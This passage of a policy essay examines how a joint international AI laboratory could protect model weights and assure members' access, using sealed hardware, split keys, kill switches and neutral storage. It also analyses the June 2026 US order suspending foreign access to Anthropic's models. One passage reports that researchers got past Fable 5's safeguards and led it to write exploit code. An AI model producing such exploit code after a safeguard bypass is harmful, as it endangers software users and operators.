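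2. Start. The ministry's staff start the program in protected memory. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, which would come out differently if anyone had changed the program.
3. Proof. The machine signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip and sends it to the laboratory's key server. Engineers call this attestation. The signed message includes a random number that the server has just supplied, so the ministry can't reuse an old proof.
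4. Key release. The server checks the signature, the fingerprint, and whether the manufacturer has revoked the chip's certificate. If everything is in order, it sends the key in a form that only this machine can open.
5. Use. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and answers the ministry's requests. The laboratory sees neither the requests nor the answers.

Under NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the operator of the site decides when the machine starts and whether it is available, but cannot read the weights.

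These five steps don't let the laboratory stop a model that is already running. The laboratory can refuse to release the key again, but a member could leave the machine on for years. To make a recall possible, the program inside the seal has to check a licence, a signed message with an end date, and shut down when the licence expires. The member can't forge a new licence but might try to set the machine's clock back, so the program would need either a clock that the member can't change or a licence for a fixed number of answers instead of days.

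The check could also be built into the chip. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a small extra processor that needs a new signed certificate at intervals, without which the chip slows down or stops. He proposes this mainly to make smuggled chips useless, but it would work on a former member's chips too. Manufacturers would first have to develop the processor and include it in new chips, whereas a licence check in software could run on today's hardware.

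### What can companies already install in a customer's building?

Several companies that keep their weights secret now run their models on customers' premises. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's on-premises platform offered two versions of Gemini 2.5, with confidential computing on both ordinary processors and AI chips. Google sells the platform in two forms, one connected to Google's network and one fully cut off from outside networks.

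In April 2026, Cirrascale (2026), an American cloud company, announced that it would also offer Gemini on this platform. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the product as a single server with eight NVIDIA chips that can stand in the customer's own building and work without an outside connection. The model is held only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, the machine shuts down, records the violation, and has to go back to one of the companies. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer briefly connects the server to Google over a private line or exchanges the server for another.

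This arrangement is close to what a joint laboratory would need. The customer has privacy and physical possession of the server, and Google decides who gets the next version of the model. But the server seems less suitable as a reserve for a national emergency. If a power cut erased the model during a dispute with Google, the customer would presumably need Google's help to load it again.

In a different arrangement, AWS put Claude models inside customers' data centres for the first time on December 2, 2026. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), the customer provides the space and electricity, while AWS installs and operates the machines. The customer can share the machines with others it trusts, such as the agencies in a national AI programme. Claude Fable is available only in a limited number of regions, according to Wheatley's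 *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026). Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are coming to the same service.

AWS says its staff can't see what customers ask the models. But they operate the machines, so a government that feared a cutoff would gain little from keeping the machines on its own premises.

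Licences that a model owner can withdraw are at an earlier stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes WCM, a draft standard from the company OPAQUE that lets the owner end access if the agreed conditions change. An OPAQUE executive says "WCM protects the model from the customer". OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. The public demonstration runs on an ordinary computer with made-up evidence, so it tests the logic but not the chips.

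Banks and hospitals are the obvious customers for this technology, because they want to keep their data private and have little reason to attack the machine. A state with a large intelligence service might have both the motive and the skill to attack it.

### How strong is the seal?

In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks on confidential computing, *TEE.fail* and Battering RAM. Both require opening the server and attaching a device to its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current processors encrypt memory, which manufacturers can fix only by changing the hardware. Intel (2025) replied that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. Users of AMD's version must likewise trust whoever houses the running machine not to attack it physically, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to it.

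That trust is reasonable for most cloud customers. A large cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if it attacked its own customers, and *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better. But if a sealed copy is kept in a member state, the guards work for the government that may want to open the machine.

Attestation doesn't solve this because, as Pogorelec points out, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an intact chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's secret. The laboratory could send its key to an ordinary computer run by an intelligence service, mistaking it for an approved machine.

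Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by RAND, an American research organisation, that sets security levels for weights. The top two are for models whose theft would be especially dangerous, and the highest is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Both levels require confidential computing with protection against physical attacks. Today's chips don't provide that physical protection by themselves, so a laboratory that wanted to meet either level would also have to secure the room where the chips are kept.

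The laboratory could place its own staff, cameras and tamper-evident seals around the machines, perhaps with guards from several member states. The host government could expel them, but the laboratory would notice and refuse to renew the licence. Belfield describes another check, in which a server sends a chip a challenge and measures how long the reply takes. This shows whether someone has moved the chip far from where it should be, but not whether someone has opened the machine.

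Everyone also has to trust the chip manufacturer, because attestation depends on its secrets and certificates. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American. If the US government could make a manufacturer revoke certificates, it might stop sealed copies in other countries from restarting. If it could make the manufacturer certify a fake machine as genuine, it might obtain the weights. There is no evidence that it has done either to a model, but a laboratory founded to reduce dependence on the United States should account for this risk.

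### What happens to a sealed copy when its holder leaves?

When a state's membership ends, the laboratory stops renewing its licence, and the model runs until the licence expires. The former member still has the encrypted file, which is useless without a key. It may also still own the machines, and could run an open-weight model on them unless their hardware has the kind of lock Belfield describes.

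The length of the licence determines how much warning a member gets. If a licence lasted 90 days and the laboratory replaced it every 30 days, a state that was suddenly cut off would have 60 to 90 days of service left. That would cover much of the time its ministries need to switch to another model. A warship could also use the model for that long without contact with the laboratory. With a one-day licence, the laboratory could withdraw a sealed copy about as easily as API access.

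But those 60 to 90 days would also give a departing state time to attack the machine with no inspectors present. After that, if the program has erased the key and the decrypted weights, there is nothing left to extract. A state that wants the weights therefore has to get them while the licence is valid, and it might prefer to do so while it is still a member, without the laboratory knowing.

As with a full copy, this risk may be acceptable for an ordinary model, but not for one that could help design a biological weapon. The laboratory shouldn't put a sealed copy of such a model in any state it wouldn't trust with the weights.

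Sealed copies also make distillation easier. The member's requests never reach the laboratory, so it can't look for signs of copying, and the member can collect answers as fast as its machines produce them. The laboratory could build filters and a quota into the approved program, and the fingerprint would show if anyone had removed them. But the laboratory would have to set the quota high enough for normal government work.

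### Splitting the key among the founders

Forethought's plan to give each founder part of the encrypted weights can use a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method divides a secret number into n shares so that any k of them recover the number, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To share a secret s, the scheme picks random numbers a₁ to aₖ₋₁ and forms:

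f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

The first holder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), the point where the curve crosses the vertical axis.

Suppose that the secret is 42, there are five holders, and any three should be able to recover it. With the random numbers 10 and 3, the polynomial is f(x) = 42 + 10x + 3x². The holders receive 55, 74, 99, 130 and 167. If the first three meet, they can work out the parabola through their points and find where it crosses the axis. For these three points, the calculation is:

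3 × 55 − 3 × 74 + 99 = 42

Two holders can't work out the secret, because every possible secret fits some parabola through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a prime, so two shares don't make any secret more likely than another.

The founders could encrypt the weights with a short key, divide the key among themselves, and keep copies of the encrypted file in several countries. This is simpler than dividing the weights themselves. In Shamir's secret sharing, each share is as large as the secret, so each founder would have to store a terabyte for a one-terabyte model.

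Forethought has nine founders and a two-thirds rule, so n is 9, k is 6, and the polynomial has degree 5. Any six founders can unlock the weights. Any four can block this by keeping their shares to themselves, because only five are left. Other thresholds would change the balance:

| Founders needed to unlock | Founders who can block | Shares that can be lost before nobody can unlock |
|---|---|---|
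| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the founders (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. With a threshold of six shares, they would be one short, and the other four founders (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could block them only if all four withheld their shares. With a threshold of five, the alliance could unlock the weights by itself.

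The United States might object that this gives it too little control. With 52% of the equity, it could block a vote to release the weights, but it would hold only one of the nine key shares, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders don't include it. The laboratory could fix this by encrypting the file twice, with one key for the United States and another that any five of the eight other founders could recover. But then the United States alone could stop the others from ever using their stored copies, even after it had seized the data centres, which is the case Forethought wants to guard against.

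If the host's engineers created the key on an ordinary computer, they could keep a copy of the whole key when they handed out the shares. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention protected hardware that generates and stores keys itself. Cryptographic methods also let several parties create a shared key together without any of them seeing it.

When a founder leaves, the others can make its share useless. They add a second random polynomial whose value at zero is 0, which changes all their shares but not the secret. The former founder's share can't be combined with the new ones. This works only if the others delete their old shares, because any five who kept theirs could still unlock the file with the former founder. With eight founders, a two-thirds rule would still require six, so any three could block the unlocking.

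### Why can't the weights stay divided while the model runs?

A divided key protects the weights only while nobody is using them. Once six founders have unlocked the weights for a data centre, its machines hold the complete weights in memory for as long as the model serves users. The host could then obtain them without any shares of the key if it gained access to that memory.

In principle, the weights could stay divided even during the calculation, because cryptographers know how to compute with shares. To add two divided numbers, each holder adds its own shares, but to multiply them, the holders have to exchange messages, and a language model does an enormous number of multiplications for every word. In 2023, a research system called PUMA ran a small model with seven billion weights across three servers this way and took about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 300-token hospital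 summary would take 25 hours.

Later systems are faster, but distance would remain a problem. Suppose a model had 100 layers, each layer needed ten exchanges, and a message took a quarter of a second to go from London to Wellington and back. The machines would spend over four minutes per token waiting for messages. A related method, homomorphic encryption, calculates directly on encrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that such methods were not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require.

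For now, the more practical option is to combine a divided key with sealed hardware. Each founder would run its own key server. When a data centre starts the model, the machine sends its proof to all nine servers, and each server that accepts the proof sends its share of the key directly to the machine's protected memory. Once it has six shares, the machine assembles the key, and no person or government ever holds the whole key. The same six-of-nine rule could apply to renewing the licence.

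A host that wanted the weights would then have to break the seal on hardware it physically controls. This is hard, but the 2025 attacks show that it is possible.

Training also requires decrypted weights, so splitting the key afterwards would not stop someone who had copied them during training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate its weights from the start of training, so that even the owner has no direct access to them. The founders would need a similar arrangement at the data centre where the model is trained.

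### A shut-off switch for every founder

Forethought proposes kill switches for every founder. If the US government seized a data centre, Japan's leaders, for example, could turn off the machines. That would erase the weights from memory, and the stored file would be encrypted, so the United States would have only the chips and a file it couldn't read.

A switch that depends on an incoming "stop" signal may fail when the founders need it most, because soldiers who control the building can cut its cables. It is safer to make the machines stop unless they keep receiving approval, as with the expiring licence or Belfield's chip certificates. The host can't forge an approval, and blocking approvals would stop the machines. But a broken undersea cable could then shut down hospital services in several countries, unless the approvals last long enough for someone to repair the cable.

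A switch that any founder can use also lets any founder stop the service for everyone. Suppose that each of the nine founders' switches has a 1% chance per year of being used wrongly, for example because of stolen passwords or a dispute over fishing rights. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6% a year, and about 60% over ten years. If stopping the service required two founders to act in the same year, the chance would fall to about 0.3% a year. The 1% is invented, and a crisis that affected several founders at once would make the 0.3% estimate too low.

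Requiring two founders to agree before stopping the machines would somewhat slow the response to a real seizure, though two governments could probably agree within hours if soldiers were in the building. Alternatively, the treaty could let one founder stop the machines for two days and require more founders to extend the stop. An angry founder might still disrupt the host for two days at a time, so the treaty would need some penalty for misuse.

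A founder threatening to leave could also use the switch as leverage, and the laboratory would have to cancel its access to the switch when the founder left. Members without a switch would have to trust those with one to use it sensibly. Under Forethought's plan, every state that joined after the first nine would be without one.

For training, Belfield describes a version he calls multiparty control, in which chips would start a large training run only after all the parties had approved it cryptographically. Each party would therefore have a veto. Blocking a new training run harms nobody who already relies on a model, so a veto for each founder makes more sense for training than for a service that hospitals use every day.

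### Would a neutral country help?

The founders could also put the weights in a country that is unlikely to seize them. Estonia did something like this with its own data. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps backup copies of important state registers in a government data centre in Luxembourg, so that the Estonian state could continue to work if an invader or a cyber attack destroyed the originals. People call this a data embassy. The ordinary treaty on embassies wasn't written to cover data centres, so the two countries agreed separately that Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission and may not search or seize what is inside.

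CERN has similar protection for a whole laboratory. Its site crosses the border between Switzerland and France, and officials of either country need the consent of CERN's director-general to enter. In an emergency such as a fire, they may assume consent.

Inviolability of this kind stops the host country's police, tax officials and courts from lawfully entering the building. It doesn't secure the building's electricity or network connection, or affect laws that apply to the laboratory's suppliers and staff elsewhere. It also depends on the host keeping its word. Luxembourg has little to gain from Estonia's land register, but the weights of the world's best model would be much more tempting, both to the host and to any larger country that could pressure it.

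Immunity also protects the laboratory, not its members. If the laboratory's board unfairly cut off a member, inviolable premises would make it harder for that member to get help from a local court.

A country's size is another limit. Belfield estimates that the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, several times what Luxembourg uses on average. A small neutral country could easily store one terabyte of weights and might serve a moderate number of users, but the training and most of the serving would probably have to happen somewhere larger.

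Neutral storage is therefore most useful as a reserve. If the United States seized the data centres on its territory, the other founders could take the encrypted file from the neutral country, unlock it with six shares, and run it on the half of the project's computers that Forethought would place outside the United States. The stored copy would play a similar role to the uranium reserve the IAEA keeps in Kazakhstan.

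Microsoft made a promise of this type in April 2025, when European governments worried that Washington might order American cloud companies to stop serving them. The company said it would keep backup copies of its code in a secure store in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use the code if they needed it to keep services running. It also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services.

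A backup of this kind is useful only to someone who can run it. Microsoft's European partners would need data centres, electricity and engineers who know the code. A model's weights and the program that runs them are much simpler to set up than a whole cloud business. Whoever holds the copy would still need enough chips and would have to test it regularly, because a copy that has never been run may not work.

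The deposit also has to be complete before a dispute begins. If only Microsoft employees in the United States can open the store, an American court or agency could order them not to open it. A joint laboratory could avoid this by giving governments shares of the key in advance, as in Forethought's plan.

### Does export law still reach the weights?

Weights moved to Switzerland would still be subject to American law. US export rules apply to controlled technology of American origin wherever it is, so sending such weights from Geneva to Tokyo could require an American licence, just as sending them from California would. If a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, this counts as an export to the employee's country. The rules also require American citizens abroad to get permission before helping with certain military and weapons projects.

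A third way a state could control the weights is through the chips used to train them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, including some trained outside the United States on advanced chips made with American technology. It announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it. A later government could revive the idea. It wouldn't have to for models made in the United States, since the department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

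The legal position of a joint laboratory would depend partly on who does the work. In Forethought's plan, the organisation owns the models but hires one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop them. An international organisation's treaty can give it immunity, but wouldn't automatically cover an American contractor. If the US government ordered the contractor to stop sending updates to the data centres in Japan, its engineers would face penalties at home for disobeying.

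The treaty could oblige the United States to exempt the laboratory's weights, contractors and staff from its export rules. This would matter a lot to the other founders, because an order against a member would then violate the treaty. Congress could still authorize such an order, because under US law a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and a company in the United States would have to follow the newer law.

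A laboratory without American founders or contractors, such as the European one in Paris, would avoid most of these problems with the origin of its weights. It would still have to check which employees are American citizens, and it would probably train on NVIDIA chips. If the US government objected to how the laboratory used its model, it could refuse to license the next delivery of chips without restricting the weights themselves.

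## Why do states resist depending on a service that can be switched off?

Sealed hardware and divided keys make it harder for one state to take over a joint laboratory's model. But a member with hosted access would still depend on others' decisions for a service that its hospitals and courts use every day. Many governments dislike such dependence even when the service is good and the provider is an ally. They usually object in the name of sovereignty, which covers several different aims.

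### What do governments mean by AI sovereignty?

Stauffacher distinguishes three kinds of sovereignty. Infrastructure sovereignty is control over computers, data centres and cloud services. Capability sovereignty is the ambition to train leading models at home. Regulatory sovereignty is the right to set national rules on data, content and the use of AI. He thinks infrastructure sovereignty is mainly about resilience and fits well with international cooperation, while the other two cause most of the friction. For example, a country that competes to build frontier models has less reason to accept outside safety limits.

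Hosted access would change that ranking. Members of a joint laboratory would keep their own laws on what a hospital or a police force may do with the model. They would also own part of a frontier developer, which would give them more capability than most could have alone. But they would not control the machines that run the model or, if the machines were on their territory, would not hold the key. Control over the machines would be the hardest kind of sovereignty for the laboratory to grant, although Stauffacher considers it the easiest to reconcile with cooperation.

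Stauffacher also explains why poorer states may distrust a promise of access. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, and the others promised to share peaceful nuclear technology. Many governments in the Global South think they got less than they were promised. He concludes that a similar bargain for AI would be credible only if access were real, funded and early. Hosted access could start early, but a sceptical government might not count it as real if somebody else can switch it off.

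States without a frontier AI developer can use foreign systems and risk a cutoff, or limit their use of AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website about the plan by Abecassis and colleagues, describes the dilemma: "dependency invites exploitation, but restraint invites weakness". Few countries can escape it alone, because American firms control nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, while China has 15% and Europe 5%.

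The article proposes that mid-sized economies share the cost of training a model and then each run it independently on their own computers. This works only if members get the weights, or at least sealed copies they can rely on. With hosted access, a member would depend on the laboratory instead of on Washington or Beijing. Having a vote there would be a real improvement, but the other members could outvote it.

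### Should access come before ownership?

*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, argues that governments worry too much about ownership, since full self-sufficiency is too expensive and slow, and impossible for most countries. The paper defines sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices in an interdependent world. By that definition, a country that refuses the best models because they are foreign loses sovereignty, since it will be less able to defend itself or run good public services. The first of the paper's seven recommendations is to secure access to frontier models and computing power.

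They recommend that a government decide which tasks it must be able to do at home, keep some domestic computing power for health care and national security, and have fallback options in case a foreign provider stops its service. They also warn about "sovereignty as a service", in which companies sell local clouds and hardware bundles that look independent but deepen the customer's dependence.

The two sides disagree less about the goal than about how much to spend on the fallback, which depends on how likely a cutoff is and how good the replacement would be. Open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by only a few months in general ability, which helps the case for access first. The likelihood of a cutoff was mostly guesswork when Song and colleagues published their paper in January 2026, but five months later governments had a case to study.

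### What happened in June 2026?

The case involved a company's models, not a joint laboratory's. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview. On June 2, the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not name them, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported a day earlier that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join.

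A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a single newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to end all access to two of its models by foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the US law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

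It is unclear how much work the order interrupted in Europe, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. But the order did not name Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had offered the new Glasswing partners on June 2, and those partners had to meet security requirements before they could start.

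American organisations got access back first. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Every organisation on the list was American, according to Chatham House. Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

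### On what grounds did Washington act?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis odd. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners from all countries. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

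It is also uncertain whether using a model over a network counts as an export. Users of Fable 5 never see the weights, and the bureau had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. According to the essay, the government would probably reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so that access amounts to a transfer of the technology, but this argument probably wouldn't work because the existing rules don't treat the mere possibility of extraction as a release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework more plausible, but he points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the law didn't already clearly cover it.

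The order means that American export law may apply to the service of a joint laboratory in the United States even if the weights never leave the country. The host government could therefore try to stop the laboratory from answering a member's requests.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called this a serious cyber danger and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

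Anthropic disagreed. It tested other models on the same tasks, and all of them could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could easily get elsewhere. The company then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects harmless requests more often.

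Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk. In a June 18 letter, four House members, two from each party, had asked what evidence the department had, who could decide to restore access, and by what criteria (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, published by the office of Rep. Liccardo). A health minister in Lisbon had little chance of finding out what even members of Congress had to ask.

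### How did the allies react?

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the US export controls should not discriminate against partners, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said the controls showed that over-reliance on certain models leaves countries vulnerable, according to The Edge Singapore. French far-left leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon said his party would not let France become a "digital colony" of the United States. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists similar demands for sovereignty from the French centre and from the French and Dutch far right, though these parties and Mélenchon's agree on few other questions of technology policy.

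In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council thinks data centres on French soil might help France negotiate with Washington but would not prevent a shutdown of American services. It also mentions two earlier cutoffs. In 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after a US executive order. More recently, Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services because the United States had sanctioned him.

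At a G7 meeting in France from June 15 to 17, leaders discussed an exemption that would let a limited number of partners regain access to American frontier models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that this would benefit both sides because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are interconnected, The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports. The leaders settled nothing at the meeting, but President Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

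A list of trusted partners would have restored the service but not removed the worry, because whoever writes the list can also remove partners from it. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe Europe's best cyber defence tool as something that a private company grants and a foreign government licenses and can revoke at will.

The direct damage was probably small, since the suspension lasted 18 days and users could fall back on slightly older models. Governments reacted to what the order implied about future access. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on research and a workshop held that month, the reaction abroad focused mostly on the American "kill switch" and much less on the dangerous abilities that had supposedly made the order necessary.

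### Three joint programmes that ended a country's access

Anthropic's foreign users were customers, not members of a shared programme. Three older cases are closer to a joint laboratory because the country that lost access had contributed money, parts or staff.

The first example is Britain and Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Anyone can use Galileo's open signal, but its Public Regulated Service is an encrypted signal for armed forces, police and emergency services that is harder to jam or fake. Britain had put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, and a British company built navigation equipment for the satellites. Under EU rules that Britain had helped to make, a non-member could use the encrypted signal only if it signed a special agreement with the EU.

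In 2018, before Britain left the EU, the European Commission started to keep British companies out of Galileo's most sensitive contracts, and the EU moved a back-up security centre from England to Spain. Prime Minister Theresa May set aside £92 million to study a national alternative, which would have cost an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion. She also announced that the British armed forces would not use Galileo. Britain left the EU in January 2020 and lost its place in the programme when the transition period ended that December.

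Britain lost access to Galileo's encrypted signal because it left the EU, under a rule that already existed. Nothing suggests that the prospect of losing the signal affected its decision to leave. Galileo was a very small part of the argument about Brexit, and most voters had probably never heard of the encrypted signal. The loss was also bearable, because British forces could still use the encrypted signal of the American GPS. The government cancelled its plan for a national satellite navigation system in September 2020.

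Turkey lost far more when the United States removed it from the F-35 programme. It had joined in 2002 as a partner helping to pay for the aircraft's development, and it planned to buy 100. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts. In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system, for about $2.5 billion. The United States objected that the system's radar could help Russia learn to detect the F-35. After repeated warnings, in June 2019 it gave Turkey until July 31 to give up the S-400. The first Russian deliveries arrived on July 12, and the White House announced Turkey's removal five days later.

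Turkey said it had paid about $1.4 billion, but it never took home any aircraft, even those the manufacturer had already built for it. The Pentagon expected Turkish companies to miss out on more than $9 billion of work over the life of the programme. Moving that work elsewhere cost the United States an estimated $500 million to $600 million.

Turkey was expelled from the F-35 programme for buying Russian S-400 air defences, and it called the decision unilateral and unjustified. The purchase took place outside the programme, although the American objection did concern the aircraft's security. The United States had clearly threatened to expel Turkey, but Turkey bought the system anyway. It has since put more effort into its own fighter, the Kaan, which it had started developing years earlier. The Kaan first flew in February 2024, but with American engines, and Turkey still needs Washington's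 permission to get more of them.

CERN's break with Russia was slower. Russia was never a member, but it had observer status and cooperation agreements, and about a thousand scientists from Russian institutes were working on CERN's experiments. CERN suspended the observer status in March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2022 its council announced that it intended to let the agreements expire, and the one with Russia ended on November 30, 2024.

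By then about 500 scientists still had ties to Russian institutes, and they lost access to CERN's site and the right to take part in its experiments. CERN had to find about 40 million Swiss francs to replace equipment that Russia had promised for an upgrade of its main accelerator. Russian physicists can still read CERN's results because CERN publishes them. Some still work there through an international institute near Moscow that has its own agreement with CERN.

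Russia had not left CERN or broken its scientific rules. The member states punished it for the war in Ukraine, and the punishment did not change the war. It was unreasonable to expect it to, since the Russian government cares much less about physics than about Ukraine.

### What separates a cutoff after exit from a cutoff without one?

| Case | Had the country left? | Why did access end? | Warning | What could the country have done to keep access? |
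|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Galileo | Yes | A rule about non-members | Almost three years | Stay in the EU or negotiate an agreement |
| Turkey, F-35 | No | It bought a Russian weapon | More than a year | Cancel the purchase |
| Russia, CERN | No | It invaded Ukraine | More than two years | End the war, perhaps |
| Foreign users, Anthropic's models | No | Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard | About 90 minutes, for the company | Nothing |

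The last column matters most for a joint laboratory. Britain could see in advance what it would lose by leaving, so the rule gave it a reason to stay, though not a strong enough one. Turkey also had a choice, although the United States attached the condition long after Turkey had joined and paid. But a French hospital that used Fable 5 in June 2026 had done nothing wrong, and neither it nor the French government could have kept the model running by acting differently.

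None of the three countries gave in, so these cases do not show that the threat of a cutoff works. They also don't show that it never works, because when a threat succeeds, the country stays or drops its plan, no cutoff takes place, and the case doesn't appear in a list like this one. Song and colleagues mention a deal in which conditions on access did affect a state's conduct. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export controls and limits on its work with China in return for secure access to advanced American computing power. It knew the terms before it agreed and could keep its access by honouring them.

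The terms of a cutoff also affect how secure other states feel. When Britain lost the encrypted signal, a loyal EU member such as Portugal had no reason to worry about its own access. The order against Anthropic's models hit every foreign country at once, and each could conclude that good relations with Washington had not protected it. Turkey's case probably falls in between. A partner that never planned to buy Russian weapons might feel safe, or might wonder which of its purchases the United States would object to next.

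### How does an unfair cutoff weaken the deterrent?

Hosted access discourages a member from leaving only if the member expects to keep its access by staying. Suppose that losing access would cost a state L, and that it sees a probability p that the laboratory will cut it off unfairly within five years even if it stays. If it leaves, it loses L for certain. If it stays, it expects to lose p × L. What holds it in the laboratory is the difference:

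(1 − p) × L

Under the exit-loss model's invented costs, for example, a state whose replacement trails by 6.5 months loses $3.25 billion over five years from the lag and $250 million from the interruption, so L is $3.5 billion. If the state fully trusts the laboratory, its incentive to stay is worth $3.5 billion. If it puts the chance of an unfair cutoff at 20%, that incentive falls to $2.8 billion. This calculation somewhat overstates the drop because it treats an unfair cutoff as permanent and immediate.

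The bigger effect is that worried states may build an alternative. Suppose that ten member states build a model of their own that trails the laboratory's by only three months, and keep it ready for use. Losing access would then cost each of them $1.5 billion instead of $3.5 billion. At a 20% risk of losing access, this protection is worth $400 million to each state and $4 billion to the group over five years. At a 2% risk, it is worth only $400 million to the group. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and according to the article on the OECD's website, this should reach several billion within a few years. The ten states might therefore pay for their own model if they thought the risk was 20%, but probably wouldn't if they thought it was 2%.

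| Risk of an unfair cutoff in five years | Do the members have their own alternative? | What a member loses by leaving instead of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | $3.5 billion |
| 20% | No | $2.8 billion |
| 20% | Yes | $1.2 billion |

Once members have an alternative to the laboratory's service, it protects them against a fair cutoff as well as it does against an unfair one. A state that wants to leave for bad reasons can use it too, so the laboratory loses about two-thirds of its leverage over that state. The laboratory can't regain that leverage by apologising or restoring access, because the members have already paid for the alternative.

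The reaction to the June 2026 order shows signs of this, though the timing makes it hard to tell what caused what. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain. It also predicts that restrictions will push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The European Commission had announced its technological sovereignty package shortly before the order, and Carney had called for a coalition of middle powers earlier in the year. But according to Semafor's *US Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*, the order made Europe's plans more urgent. The European laboratory in Paris followed in December.

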